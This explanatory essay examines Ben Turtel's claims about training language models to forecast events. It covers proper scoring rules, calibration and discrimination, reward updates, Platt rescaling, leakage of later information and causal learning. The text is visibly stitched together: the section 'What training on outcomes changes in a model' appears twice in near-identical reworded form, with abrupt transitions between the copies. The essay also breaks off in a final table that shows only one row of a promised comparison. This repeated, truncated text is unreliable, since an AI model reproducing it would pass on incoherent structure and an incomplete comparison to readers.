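# Ben Turtel on automated forecasting and AI judgment under uncertainty

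## What Turtel claims, and how forecasts are scored

Ben Turtel is a software engineer and entrepreneur who trains language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to forecast events. He is the founder and chief executive of Lightning Rod Labs. Before that he spent six years at Google, where he founded a children's reading app with over 20 million users, according to his biography on the page for CoreWeave's podcast series *AI Cloud Essentials*. His company sells forecasts from its own models, called Foresight, and builds custom models for clients, so he has a commercial interest in almost everything he says about them. The company's results page, *The Future is the Label*, also lists $1.6 million in charitable grants from Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy in September 2026.

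A forecast here is a probability attached to a question that will have a definite answer by a set date. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of whether the March 2026 report would show US consumer prices up at least 4.0% over the year. One co-author is Philip Tetlock, whose research identified "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate forecasting records. A question's "resolution" means both its answer and the moment the answer becomes known. Turtel's central idea is outcome-based training, which means letting a model forecast, waiting for the resolution, scoring the forecast, and adjusting the model towards whatever scored well. His company calls its version Foresight Learning. He thinks this training teaches a model judgment and that reading more text does not.

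### Turtel's claims

In September 2025 Turtel told a reporter that predicting the future "tends to be a verifiable problem", and that this is also how people learn. "Verifiable" is a technical term from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the source of much of language models' recent progress in mathematics and coding. In this method, a program checks each attempt, for example by running tests on code or comparing a number with the correct answer, and training reinforces the attempts that pass. A forecast can be checked by waiting for the outcome. The forum post announcing *Future as Label*, a January 2026 paper that Turtel wrote with three colleagues, makes the same comparison to people, who "constantly form expectations about the world" and notice when they are wrong.

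The method doesn't depend on the analogy with people. The word "verifiable" matters more, but it fits forecasting less well than mathematics. A failed test shows that a program is wrong, but an event that doesn't happen shows very little about a 70% forecast, since three in ten such events should fail to happen. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, where they call the outcomes "inherently noisy and delayed". A single outcome is weak evidence about a forecaster, though several hundred together are decent evidence.

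Turtel's second theme is that knowing a lot is different from judging well. On Lightning Rod's Product Hunt launch page in mid-2026, he wrote that frontier models, the most capable general models of the day, "are trained to produce plausible text, not well-calibrated probabilities". A July 2026 post on the Lightning Rod Labs blog says that "having more information memorized isn't the same" as being able to reason over it. That post has no byline, and the blog has two authors, Turtel and Zack Johnson, so the wording is the company's and not necessarily Turtel's.

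This seems about half right. "Plausible text" describes the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word. Leading models then go through reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, which isn't training for plausibility and which Turtel and his co-authors took as their starting point in 2025. The better complaint is that such training doesn't score a model's probabilities against events. Judgment also depends on memorised knowledge, such as how often incumbents lose or announced mergers fall through. In 2026, Turtel and his colleagues told their own models to fall back on "durable background knowledge" when the supplied news was thin.

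He also likes forecasting as a general test of AI because, he says, it is "impossible to hack since the outcomes haven't happened yet". That is true only of live questions. The company also runs tests on past events, where later information can reach the model. Turtel wrote on the Lightning Rod Labs blog on August 27, 2025, that such backtests "are never perfect".

Turtel's boldest claim is that a model trained for prediction "learns cause and effect relationships". He makes it in *How We Built the #1 AI Forecaster*, a signed post on the Lightning Rod Labs blog dated April 2, 2026, to explain how his much smaller model could out-forecast frontier models. His example is a model that has learned that tariff announcements on a certain country typically cause a two- to three-day spike in shipping futures. He argues that this model can apply what it learned to the next announcement, whereas a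 model that has only memorised past price movements will struggle when the next tariff looks different.

He hedges this claim more than the post's sub-heading ("Cause and Effect, Not Pattern Matching") suggests. He begins the passage with "We believe" and ends it by saying that over time such training "may create pressure to encode the patterns that actually drive outcomes". In an unsigned July post, the company dropped the hedges and wrote that Foresight "learns the causes that move an outcome".

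Even the hedged version needs more evidence than a good forecasting record. A falling barometer predicts storms very well but doesn't cause them. A model trained to forecast storms would get the same reward for relying on the barometer as for learning what causes storms, because the reward depends only on the final probability and the outcome. In the 2026 experiments, Turtel and colleagues gave no separate reward for the reasoning. Likewise, a regular spike after tariff announcements helps a forecaster whether or not the announcements caused it. Knowing the causes gives a further advantage when conditions change or somebody intervenes, so those are the situations in which to test the claim.

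Turtel also claims that his company's model beats much larger ones. In the August 2025 post, he reported that Foresight-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), beat every other language model his company tried on 251 live questions from Polymarket. Polymarket is a prediction market, an exchange where the price of a contract on an event serves as a probability. A year later, the claim on Product Hunt was that Foresight "beats frontier models 100x larger". The 2025 post had estimated that the rivals were 10 to 100 times larger, so 100 times was the top of that range. Turtel acknowledged that the market still beat every model overall in 2025. He also wrote that his company's strongest results come from models tuned to narrow problems, which is a more modest claim than beating frontier models at forecasting in general.

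Finally, the April 2026 post says that "every business decision is a prediction about what will happen next", because people choose path A over path B when they predict that A will turn out better. This leaves out part of what a decision needs, which is two forecasts (what happens under A and what happens under B) and some view of what each result is worth. If a firm picks A, nobody finds out what B would have brought, so there is no training signal for that half of the comparison. The barometer problem also starts to cost money here, because a firm can pay to change something that predicts a good result but doesn't cause it.

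In January 2026, Lightning Rod Labs' *Using the Future to Train Prediction Models*, which Turtel signed, limited the method to fields with "timestamped inputs and objectively resolvable outcomes". By April the limit had loosened to any domain "where events unfold over time". The January wording is better because a reorganisation also unfolds over time, but whether it was a good idea usually can't be resolved as clearly as whether a merger closed by March.

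### The Brier score

Most of these claims are about some forecasts being better than others, and Turtel relies most on the Brier score to measure this. The Brier score is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

Suppose a model gives 80% to an event that happens, 30% to one that doesn't, and 60% to another that doesn't. The squared differences between forecast and outcome are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.36, and the Brier score is their average, about 0.163. Nearly three quarters of the total comes from the 60% forecast, the only one on the wrong side of 50%. A forecaster who gives every event 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. A forecast of 0% or 100% scores 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong.

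The squaring is there to make honesty pay. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability q but reports p. With probability q the event happens and costs (1 − p)²; otherwise it costs p². The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term doesn't contain p, so the forecaster's report can't change it. The first term is never negative and is zero only when p = q. Someone who believes the probability is 70% therefore expects a score of 0.21 by reporting 70%, 0.25 by reporting 90%, and 0.30 by reporting 100%.

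If the penalty were the gap itself rather than its square, the same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.42 for honestly saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, so a model trained on that penalty would learn to exaggerate. A proper scoring rule is a formula under which a forecaster expects the best score by stating the probability it actually believes.

The leftover term, q(1 − q), is the penalty due to uncertainty about the outcome. It is largest when q is 50% and shrinks as q nears 0 or 1, so a forecaster can lower it only by learning something that justifies a more extreme belief.

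The Brier score is one of many proper scoring rules. Another common one, the logarithmic score, is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Under both rules, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe, but the logarithmic score punishes confident mistakes more heavily. If an event happens, having forecast it at 1% instead of 10% raises the Brier penalty from 0.81 to 0.98, but doubles the logarithmic penalty from about 2.3 to 4.6. Training a model on the logarithmic score therefore discourages unwarranted near-certainty more strongly.

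### Calibration and discrimination

A single average score doesn't distinguish between two skills, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 30% of the events given a 30% probability should happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't.

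A forecaster can be well calibrated without distinguishing the questions that will resolve yes from those that won't. For example, three questions in a set of ten resolve yes. Forecaster A gives all ten a 30% chance. Forecaster B gives 60% to four of them, including the three that resolve yes, and 10% to the other six.

| | Events that happened (3) | Events that did not (7) | ECE | AUC | Brier score |
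|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 30% each | 30% each | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Forecaster B | 60% each | 60% once, 10% six times | 0.12 | 0.93 | 0.09 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between forecasts and outcomes. Forecasts with similar probabilities are grouped together, and each group's gap is the difference between its average forecast and the share of its events that happened. The average weights each group by its size. A has one group with no gap, so its ECE is 0. Events in B's 60% group happened 75% of the time and those in its 10% group never happened, so its ECE is 0.12. AUC measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen one that didn't, with ties counting half. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

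A's forecasts are perfectly calibrated but useless to anyone who wants to know which three events to prepare for. B's are less well calibrated but far more informative, and B's Brier score, which reflects both skills, is much better.

This matters for reading Turtel's results because calibration is easier to fix than discrimination. If a model's 90% forecasts come true 70% of the time, anyone can relabel them as 70% without understanding the events any better or changing how they are ranked. An improvement in ECE alone is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned judgment, let alone what causes events. Better discrimination on the same questions, with the same information, is stronger evidence.

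A trained model can also be better than another at discrimination but worse at calibration. In their main comparison, Turtel and colleagues found that the model trained on the Brier score discriminated best (AUC 0.751, against 0.741 for the one trained on the logarithmic score), while the logarithmic model was better calibrated (ECE 0.043 against 0.057). The evidence for the difference in discrimination is weak, because the average AUC was identical when the team trained each version three times. The logarithmic models were still better calibrated on average (ECE 0.043 against 0.066), though the worst of them was less well calibrated than the best Brier model.

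ECE is also noisy on small tests. Turtel's August 2025 comparison had 251 questions, so ten equal groups would hold about 25 each. Among 25 events that each have a 30% chance of happening, the share that happen varies by about nine percentage points either way through luck. A perfectly calibrated forecaster could therefore easily show an ECE of several points. The 6.0% he reported for Foresight-32B is consistent with excellent or moderately worse calibration, but the 19.2% he reported for the same model before training is too large for luck to explain.

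### The base-rate forecast

Always guessing 50% earns a score of 0.25, which is easy to beat. Turtel used that score in 2025 to orient readers, as that of a "completely ignorant guesser", but a forecaster can do better just by knowing roughly how often such questions resolve yes and giving that figure every time.

In the test set of Turtel and colleagues' 2026 paper, 28.5% of 965 questions resolved yes. Always answering 28.5% gives a Brier score of 0.285 × 0.715, or about 0.204, with perfect calibration but no discrimination. A forecaster who didn't know the test set's rate in advance could have used the 27.0% rate from the training questions and also scored 0.204. The untrained model's 0.186 is a modest improvement on this baseline, and the best trained model's 0.165 about doubles the margin.

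The Brier skill score is the percentage by which a forecaster's score falls below the base-rate score. It helps when comparing company results from different question sets, where raw Brier scores can mislead. In its own July 2026 test on Polymarket questions, Lightning Rod Labs gave its newest model, Foresight V4, a Brier score of 0.1633 and a skill score of 25.9%, which implies a base-rate score of about 0.220. The best model in the 2026 paper had almost the same Brier score, 0.1648, but its skill score works out at only about 19%, because the base-rate forecast was harder to beat on those questions. Base-rate forecasts are especially hard to beat when events are rare. If 2% of questions resolve yes, a forecaster who says 2% every time scores just under 0.02 without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones.

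## What training on outcomes changes in a model

Outcome-based training needs thousands of questions with known answers, and Turtel's company, Lightning Rod Labs, makes them from old news. Its April 2026 post on the method uses the example of a January 2025 article about the bank Capital One's plan to buy the credit-card company Discover. A language model reads the article and writes a question that somebody could have asked that day, such as whether regulators would approve the purchase by March 31, 2025. A separate model, the resolver, then searches later articles and records what happened. The company calls this Future-as-Label because later documents supply the answer (the "label") that a person would otherwise enter.

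The model being trained receives only articles dated on or before a cut-off. In *Future as Label*, a version of Google's Gemini resolved the questions and had access to the later articles but never the forecasts. The team discarded any question that Gemini couldn't resolve with high confidence.

### One update, step by step

The model answers each question several times. It picks its words partly at random, so the attempts differ in their reasoning and final probability. Suppose four attempts at the Capital One question end with 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%, and the approval doesn't arrive by the deadline. *Future as Label* used the logarithmic score as the reward, so each attempt earns the logarithm of the probability it gave to "no".

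| Forecast | Probability given to "no" | Reward | Reward minus group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | −1.609 | −0.79 |
| 60% | 40% | −0.916 | −0.10 |
| 40% | 60% | −0.511 | +0.30 |
| 20% | 80% | −0.223 | +0.59 |

The group average is −0.815. The update makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the last two and less likely to produce attempts like the first two, in proportion to the values in the final column. It acts on every word of an attempt, so it reinforces the reasoning that led to 20% whether or not that reasoning was sound.

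A single update can easily push the model toward a worse forecast. If the real chance of approval was 40%, the 20% forecast was too low, yet this update reinforces it the most because the question resolved no. Other similar questions will resolve yes and push the model the opposite way, and over many questions like these, the 40% forecasts will score best on average.

GRPO, the standard version of this algorithm, also divides each result by the spread of rewards within the group. Turtel and colleagues left that step out because it interferes with the scoring rule's incentive to be honest. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) worked out why in *AlphaBet*, an independent project at Georgia Tech and Amazon. Suppose a model forecasts 10%, 20% and 30% equally often for events that happen 20% of the time. Under the Brier score, the three forecasts earn similar rewards when the event doesn't happen and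 very different ones when it does. Dividing by the spread therefore gives more weight to cases where the event doesn't happen and less to cases where it does. By their formula for large groups, the update then pushes the model as if the event's chance were about 6%.

### What improved

For *Future as Label*, the team trained Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on 5,120 questions with cut-offs from July 2024 to January 2025. The reported model was trained for 160 steps of 32 questions each, or one pass through the set. The single pass matters because, according to *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025), longer training on outcomes can push forecasts towards 0% or 100%, probably a sign that the model isn't reasoning properly about the question.

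The test questions had cut-offs from February 2025 onwards. On 293 questions that people had written for the forecasting platform Metaculus, the Brier score fell 27%, from 0.2472 to 0.1793, and ECE fell from 0.2175 to 0.1042. On 500 questions from the company's own pipeline, the Brier score fell 19%, from 0.2432 to 0.1979, and ECE fell from 0.1732 to 0.0598. The bigger gain in Brier score came on questions the company hadn't written, which is encouraging. But the untrained model was barely better than answering 50% every time, so it had a lot of room to improve. Taking the median of seven answers from the untrained model lowered its Brier score only to 0.2390 on the Metaculus questions and raised it slightly, to 0.2481, on the company's.

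The paper doesn't report AUC, so readers can't tell how much of the gain came from calibration and how much from discrimination. The August 2026 paper with Tetlock and Ville Satopää of the business school INSEAD does report AUC. Turtel and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, five times on the same 7,076 questions, changing only the proper scoring rule used as the reward. The five rules were the logarithmic, Brier and spherical scores and two "beta" scores, one of which puts most weight on errors among low probabilities and the other on errors near 50%. They tested each model on 965 other questions, with five forecasts per question.

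They also split each model's improvement into three parts, using a method that Satopää, Tetlock and others published in 2021. Bias is a tendency to forecast too high or too low overall. Noise is scatter in the forecasts that is unrelated to the outcomes, and information is variation that tracks them. The last three columns give each part's contribution to the improvement, as a percentage of the untrained model's Brier score. A negative number means the model got worse in that respect.

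| Reward in training | Brier score | ECE | AUC | Less bias | Less noise | More information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.1861 | 0.1099 | 0.7248 | | | |
| Logarithmic | 0.1653 | 0.0434 | 0.7407 | 6.06 | 2.60 | 1.29 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.0568 | 0.7511 | 5.75 | 0.44 | 3.70 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.0538 | 0.7353 | 6.35 | −0.38 | 2.16 |
| Beta, low probabilities | 0.1677 | 0.0449 | 0.7372 | 6.63 | 0.36 | 1.90 |
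| Beta, near 50% | 0.1731 | 0.0954 | 0.7366 | 3.73 | −1.57 | 3.68 |

The overall gain is well supported. For the Brier reward, the 95% confidence interval on the improvement runs from 0.012 to 0.031. The three-way split is less certain because it comes from a statistical model of the forecasts and because its parts add up to 9.9% for the Brier reward, while the measured improvement was 11.4%.

Correcting bias accounts for about three fifths of the estimated gain with either the Brier or the logarithmic reward. The trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the base model did, which suggests that the base model's forecasts had been too high. Only 27% of the training questions resolved yes, so much of what the models learned may be that questions written from news articles usually resolve no. That is useful, and good human forecasters also start from base rates, but it is a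 limited form of judgment. Xu et al. (2026) similarly warn in their survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, that rewards based only on outcomes may encourage "base-rate policies".

The rise in AUC shows that the models did more than lower all their probabilities. But the 0.7511 in the table was higher than average. When the team repeated the training with three random seeds, the Brier-trained models had AUCs of 0.7331, 0.7334 and 0.7521, an average gain of about 0.015 over the base model. Asking the base model five times and taking the median does as well as this average (0.7415). Doing the same with the Brier-trained model in the table raises its AUC to 0.7707, so training improves AUC beyond what repeated asking achieves alone.

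The three-seed check also reversed the order of the two main rewards, with average Brier scores of 0.1651 for logarithmic training and 0.1662 for Brier training. The rewards still improved forecasts in different ways, with Brier-trained models having more information and logarithmic ones having less noise and less bias. This is consistent with their equal average AUC, because noise in single forecasts hides the Brier-trained models' extra information, and averaging several forecasts reveals it.

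Turtel and colleagues note that they used only one base model, one set of yes-or-no news questions, and one group of training settings, which they didn't tune for each reward. They also note that they did only a single run for three of the five rewards. The models wrote answers of very different lengths, so the rewards didn't get equal amounts of computing. Turtel and colleagues don't claim that any one scoring rule is best.

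### Would rescaling do as well?

If most of the gain comes from correcting bias, a method that takes much less compute might achieve it too. Platt scaling shifts and stretches a model's finished probabilities on the log-odds scale, using two numbers fitted to past questions. It doesn't change the model, and it can't improve AUC because it keeps forecasts in the same order. Neither *Future as Label* nor the scoring-rule paper compares training with Platt scaling.

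The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the improvement rescaling alone could achieve. Moving every forecast in one of the ECE's ten groups by that group's gap would lower the group's Brier score by the gap squared, so the reduction over the whole test would be at least the square of the ECE. For GPT-OSS-120B that is 0.012, more than half of the 0.021 reduction from training with the Brier reward. For Qwen3-32B on Metaculus it is 0.047 out of 0.068, about 70%. These estimates are biased in favor of rescaling because they use the test answers to choose the corrections, and part of any gap on 293 questions is due to chance.

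## What training on outcomes changes in a model

Outcome-based training needs thousands of questions with known answers, and Turtel's company, Lightning Rod Labs, makes them from old news. Its April 2026 post gives the example of a January 2025 article about Capital One's pending purchase of Discover, a credit-card company. A language model reads the article and writes a question that somebody could have asked that day, such as whether regulators would approve the purchase by March 31, 2025. A separate model, the resolver, then searches later articles and records what happened. The company calls this method Future-as-Label because later documents supply the answer, or "label", that a person would otherwise have to enter.

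The model in training receives only articles dated on or before a cut-off. In *Future as Label*, the resolver was a version of Google's Gemini, which received the later articles but never the forecasts. The team discarded any question that the resolver couldn't settle with high confidence.

### One update, step by step

The model answers each question several times. It picks its words partly at random, so the attempts differ in their reasoning and in the probability they end with. Suppose four attempts at the Capital One question end with 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%, and the approval doesn't arrive by the deadline. *Future as Label* used the logarithmic score as the reward, so the reward for each attempt is the logarithm of the probability it gave to "no".

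| Forecast | Probability given to "no" | Reward | Reward minus group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | −1.609 | −0.79 |
| 60% | 40% | −0.916 | −0.10 |
| 40% | 60% | −0.511 | +0.30 |
| 20% | 80% | −0.223 | +0.59 |

The group average is −0.815. The update makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the last two and less likely to produce ones like the first two, in proportion to the final column. It acts on every word of an attempt, so it reinforces the reasoning that led to 20% whether or not that reasoning was sound.

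A single update can easily move the model toward a worse forecast. If the real chance of approval was 40%, the 20% forecast was too low, yet it gains the most from this update. Other similar questions will resolve yes and push the model the opposite way. Over many such questions, both yes and no, the 40% forecasts will score best on average.

The standard version of this algorithm, called GRPO, also divides each result by the spread of rewards within the group. Turtel and colleagues left that step out because it interferes with the scoring rule's incentive to be honest. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an independent project at Georgia Tech and Amazon, explains how. Suppose a model forecasts 10%, 20% and 30% equally often for events that happen 20% of the time. Under the Brier score, the three forecasts earn similar rewards when the event doesn't happen and very different ones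 when it does. Dividing by the spread therefore gives "no" outcomes more weight in the update relative to "yes" outcomes. By the paper's formula for large groups, the update then moves the model's forecasts as if the event had about a 6% chance of happening.

### What improved

For *Future as Label*, the team trained Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 5,120 questions with cut-offs from July 2024 to January 2025. The reported model had 160 training steps of 32 questions each, which is one pass through the set. The length of training matters because, according to *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025), longer training on outcomes can push forecasts towards 0% or 100%, probably a sign that the model isn't reasoning properly about the question.

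The test questions had cut-offs from February 2025 onwards. On 293 questions written by people for the forecasting platform Metaculus, the Brier score fell 27%, from 0.2472 to 0.1793, and ECE fell from 0.2175 to 0.1042. On 500 questions from the company's own pipeline, the Brier score fell 19%, from 0.2432 to 0.1979, and ECE fell from 0.1732 to 0.0598. The Brier score improved more on the questions the company hadn't written, which is encouraging. But the untrained model was barely better than answering 50% every time, so it had a lot of room to improve. Taking the median of seven answers from the untrained model hardly helped (its Brier score was 0.2390 on the Metaculus questions and a slightly worse 0.2481 on the company's).

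The paper gives no AUC, so readers can't tell how much of the gain came from calibration and how much from discrimination. Turtel's August 2026 paper with Tetlock and Ville Satopää of the business school INSEAD does report AUC. Turtel and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, five times on the same 7,076 questions, changing only the scoring rule used as the reward. The five rules, all proper, were the logarithmic, Brier and spherical scores and two "beta" scores. One beta score puts most weight on errors among low probabilities, and the other on errors near 50%. They tested each model on 965 other questions, with five forecasts per question.

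They also split each model's improvement into three parts, using a method that Satopää, Tetlock and others published in 2021. Bias is a tendency to forecast too high or too low overall. Noise is scatter in the forecasts that is unrelated to the outcomes, and information is variation that tracks the outcomes. The last three columns give each part's contribution to the improvement, as a percentage of the untrained model's Brier score. A negative number means the model got worse in that respect.

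| Reward in training | Brier score | ECE | AUC | Less bias | Less noise | More information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.1861 | 0.1099 | 0.7248 | | | |
| Logarithmic | 0.1653 | 0.0434 | 0.7407 | 6.06 | 2.60 | 1.29 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.0568 | 0.7511 | 5.75 | 0.44 | 3.70 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.0538 | 0.7353 | 6.35 | −0.38 | 2.16 |
| Beta, low probabilities | 0.1677 | 0.0449 | 0.7372 | 6.63 | 0.36 | 1.90 |
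| Beta, near 50% | 0.1731 | 0.0954 | 0.7366 | 3.73 | −1.57 | 3.68 |

The overall improvement is well supported. For the Brier reward, its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.012 to 0.031. The three-way split is less certain because it comes from a statistical model of the forecasts. Its parts add up to 9.9% for the Brier reward, while the measured improvement was 11.4%.

Edison Scientific, a company that builds AI for research, ran the comparison properly in biology. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), Igoe, Grand and colleagues gave models the results of published experiments and asked for the probability that a related hypothesis would hold up, for example that a certain drug raises the activity of a certain gene. They trained an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, with the Brier score as its reward. They also applied Platt scaling to the untrained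 model, always fitting it on one half of the test questions and scoring it on the other.

| | Untrained | Untrained, rescaled | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score, reasoning first | 0.297 | 0.215 | 0.207 |
| Brier score, answering at once | 0.334 | 0.232 | 0.193 |
| AUC, reasoning first | 0.704 | 0.703 | 0.733 |
| AUC, answering at once | 0.661 | 0.658 | 0.773 |

For the model that reasons before answering, which is the closer match to Turtel's, rescaling improved the Brier score about 90% as much as training did, but only training improved discrimination. Rescaling also improved the Brier score of Claude Opus 5, a frontier model from Anthropic, from 0.277 to 0.200, which is better than the trained reasoning model's score. Comparing a trained model with a frontier model's raw probabilities can therefore be quite misleading.

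Igoe and colleagues don't see rescaling as a substitute for training, because it needs answered questions from the same field. That's a fair objection for a new kind of experiment with no track record, but it doesn't help Turtel much, since his team had 7,076 answered questions and could have fitted the two numbers with almost no effort. The fitting matters, because in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), stretching every forecast away from 50% by a fixed amount made the Brier score slightly worse, from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

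*AlphaBet* has stronger evidence of a gain that rescaling couldn't produce. Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air to search for its own evidence and forecast Polymarket events, some with more than two possible outcomes. On 230 later events, the outcome the model rated most likely was right 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6%. Rescaling stretches or flattens a forecast but doesn't change which outcome ranks first. The researchers also had one version of the model gather evidence and another read it, and found that training had improved both the searching and the forecasting.

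### Recall and leakage

A model could also look like a good forecaster because its training text contained the answer. *Future as Label* guards against this by using events that resolved after the model's knowledge cut-off, the date when its training text ends. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, argue that such dates are guidelines and that only a model's release date is a strict limit. OpenAI's stated cut-off for GPT-4o was October 2023, and the model replied that it had no information about when presidents Biden and Xi had met that year. When the researchers' prompt gave the cut-off as November, the model produced the correct date, November 15, though it may have guessed from earlier reports of the plan.

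Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025 and OpenAI released GPT-OSS in August 2025, so many of Turtel's questions fail the stricter test. The models forecast poorly before this training, which suggests they had memorized little about the outcomes. But the GPT-4o case shows that a model may not use everything it has memorized, and training on outcomes would reward it for using more of it. *AlphaBet* provides clearer evidence because all its training events came after the model's release, and the forecasts still improved. Recall is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gains from this kind of training.

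No cut-off removes general background knowledge, such as how often ceasefire talks succeed, and a forecaster shouldn't want it to. These experiments can therefore rule out that a model remembered the answer, but they don't separate its judgment from its knowledge, which Turtel's claim would require.

Later information can also get in through the articles. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched Google for pages published before each of 393 forecasting questions opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained a major clue from after that date, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. Some publishers had updated old pages, and others showed new headlines beside old articles. Some pages carried wrong dates, and sometimes a long timeline revealed that an event hadn't happened by leaving it out. On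 93 of the questions, the score of GPT-OSS-120B, the base model Turtel's team used, improved from 0.242 with clean pages to 0.108 with pages containing strong clues.

*Future as Label* excludes articles with missing or ambiguous dates, but it relies on the dates that publishers report. El Lahib and colleagues found a page marked as last updated in 2020 that mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. More careful filtering reduces leaks but doesn't eliminate them. In *OracleProto* (2026), 1.37% of the search results kept after filtering still contained leaks. If a forecast drew on ten such results and the leaks were independent, about one question in eight would include a leak. Turtel's trained models score between 0.16 and 0.20, well above 0.108, so leaks probably didn't reveal many answers. Smaller leaks could still inflate the measured benefit of training, because training rewards a model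 for using clues that the base model overlooks.

The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers got more than 80% right on one set of yes-or-no questions that another team had written after the fact from news reports. Turtel's pipeline avoids most of this problem by writing questions from the earlier article. But it still drops questions that the resolver can't settle, and newspapers seldom report that something failed to happen, so the remaining questions may differ from those a client would ask. An easy check would be to train a model on the questions alone, without any news, and measure its accuracy.

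### Does the model learn causes?

Turtel's cause-and-effect claim goes beyond calibration or discrimination, and neither *Future as Label* nor the scoring-rule paper tests it. The closest his company has come to a test is *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (2026), in which Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim trained GPT-OSS-120B to forecast monthly jumps in an index of supply problems. They used another language model to check its written reasoning for six habits before and after training. The share of answers that started from a base rate rose from 9% to 50%, and the share that used an explicit forecasting model, such as a trend that continues, rose from 25% to 96%. The share that linked particular news to its expected effect, the habit closest to causal thinking, rose only from 67% to 70%.

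In the paper's example, the trained model calculates a 35% chance if the recent trend continues and 16% if there is no trend, labels the news "mixed", and forecasts 30%. Its statistical reasoning about the index is sensible but includes very little about what disrupts supply chains. The check also recorded only whether a habit was present, not whether the reasoning was correct.

A model's written reasoning is doubtful evidence in any case. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied forecasting models that the company Eternis had trained in a similar way. When they deleted articles from the prompt of an 8-billion-parameter model, the stated reasoning stayed the same in 23% of the cases where the deletion had a large effect on the forecast. They also found that these forecasters had largely settled on an answer before the reasoning began. Deleting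 articles is a causal experiment on the forecast, but it doesn't test whether the model understands what causes the event, because a model can react strongly to a barometer reading without knowing what causes storms.

The biology study offers better evidence that training improves the weighing of evidence. Igoe and colleagues showed models one experimental result at a time and compared each change in the forecast with the change that the outcomes justified. When the untrained model answered immediately, its changes were about eight times too large. After training, they were close to the right size, which deserves to be called judgment, though not knowledge of causes.

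The improvement also may not transfer well to new fields. When Igoe and colleagues trained a version of their model on two biological fields and tested it on a third, it kept 58% to 86% of the improvement in calibration and almost none of the improvement in discrimination. Even the calibration gain may have carried over only because half the hypotheses in every field were true by design. In two of the three fields, researchers had applied a drug or disabled a gene, so the hypotheses concerned effects and not just correlations. A general skill at reasoning about cause and effect should have helped there at least a little, although facts about particular genes may matter more.

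A direct test of Turtel's claim would use cases where a correlation is the opposite of the causal effect. Shops often cut prices when demand is weak, so a price cut can predict low sales even though it raises them. If a retailer cut prices in randomly chosen shops, a model would forecast higher sales there if it had learned the causal effect, and lower sales if it had learned only the correlation.

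## Small trained models against larger models and people

A model can improve greatly and still forecast worse than a larger one. Turtel has claimed since early 2025 that his small models forecast about as well as much larger ones. His first evidence came from questions that had already resolved.

### Tests on past questions

In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025) trained two 14-billion-parameter models, Microsoft's Phi-4 and a small version of DeepSeek-R1. The team had each model forecast every training question twice, then trained it to prefer the forecast closer to the outcome. On 2,300 later Polymarket questions, Phi-4's Brier score fell from 0.221 to 0.200 and R1's from 0.212 to 0.197, improvements of about 10% and 7%. OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o scored 0.196. Control models trained on randomly ranked forecasts scored 0.214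 and 0.212, so most of the gain came from learning the outcomes rather than from extra exposure to news.

The team called its models "on par" with GPT-4o because a statistical test found no significant difference, but such a test can easily miss a real difference when the data are noisy. Based on the published spreads, the 95% interval for Phi-4 runs from a lead of about 0.008 over GPT-4o to a deficit of about 0.016, which would be three quarters of Phi-4's gain from training. To show equality, the team would have had to choose a difference too small to matter, such as 0.005, and show that the whole interval lay within that distance of zero. The test also treated the models' scores as if they came from separate sets of questions. Since all the models answered the same questions, the team could have narrowed the interval without more data by comparing scores question by question.

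Training also made the models' forecasts more extreme. The share of Phi-4's forecasts that were within about 22 percentage points of the outcome rose from 21% to 36%, while the share that missed by more than 71 points rose from 7.3% to 8.9%. The ranking method may explain some of this. If an event has a 70% chance, the higher of two forecasts is ranked better 70% of the time, even when both are already above 70%, so training keeps pushing the forecasts up. Turtel's 2026 papers use proper scoring rules, which avoid this problem.

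His next paper, *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, used a stronger model for comparison, OpenAI's reasoning model o1. These are the published results on 1,265 Polymarket questions.

| | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 14B model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| 14B model after training, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
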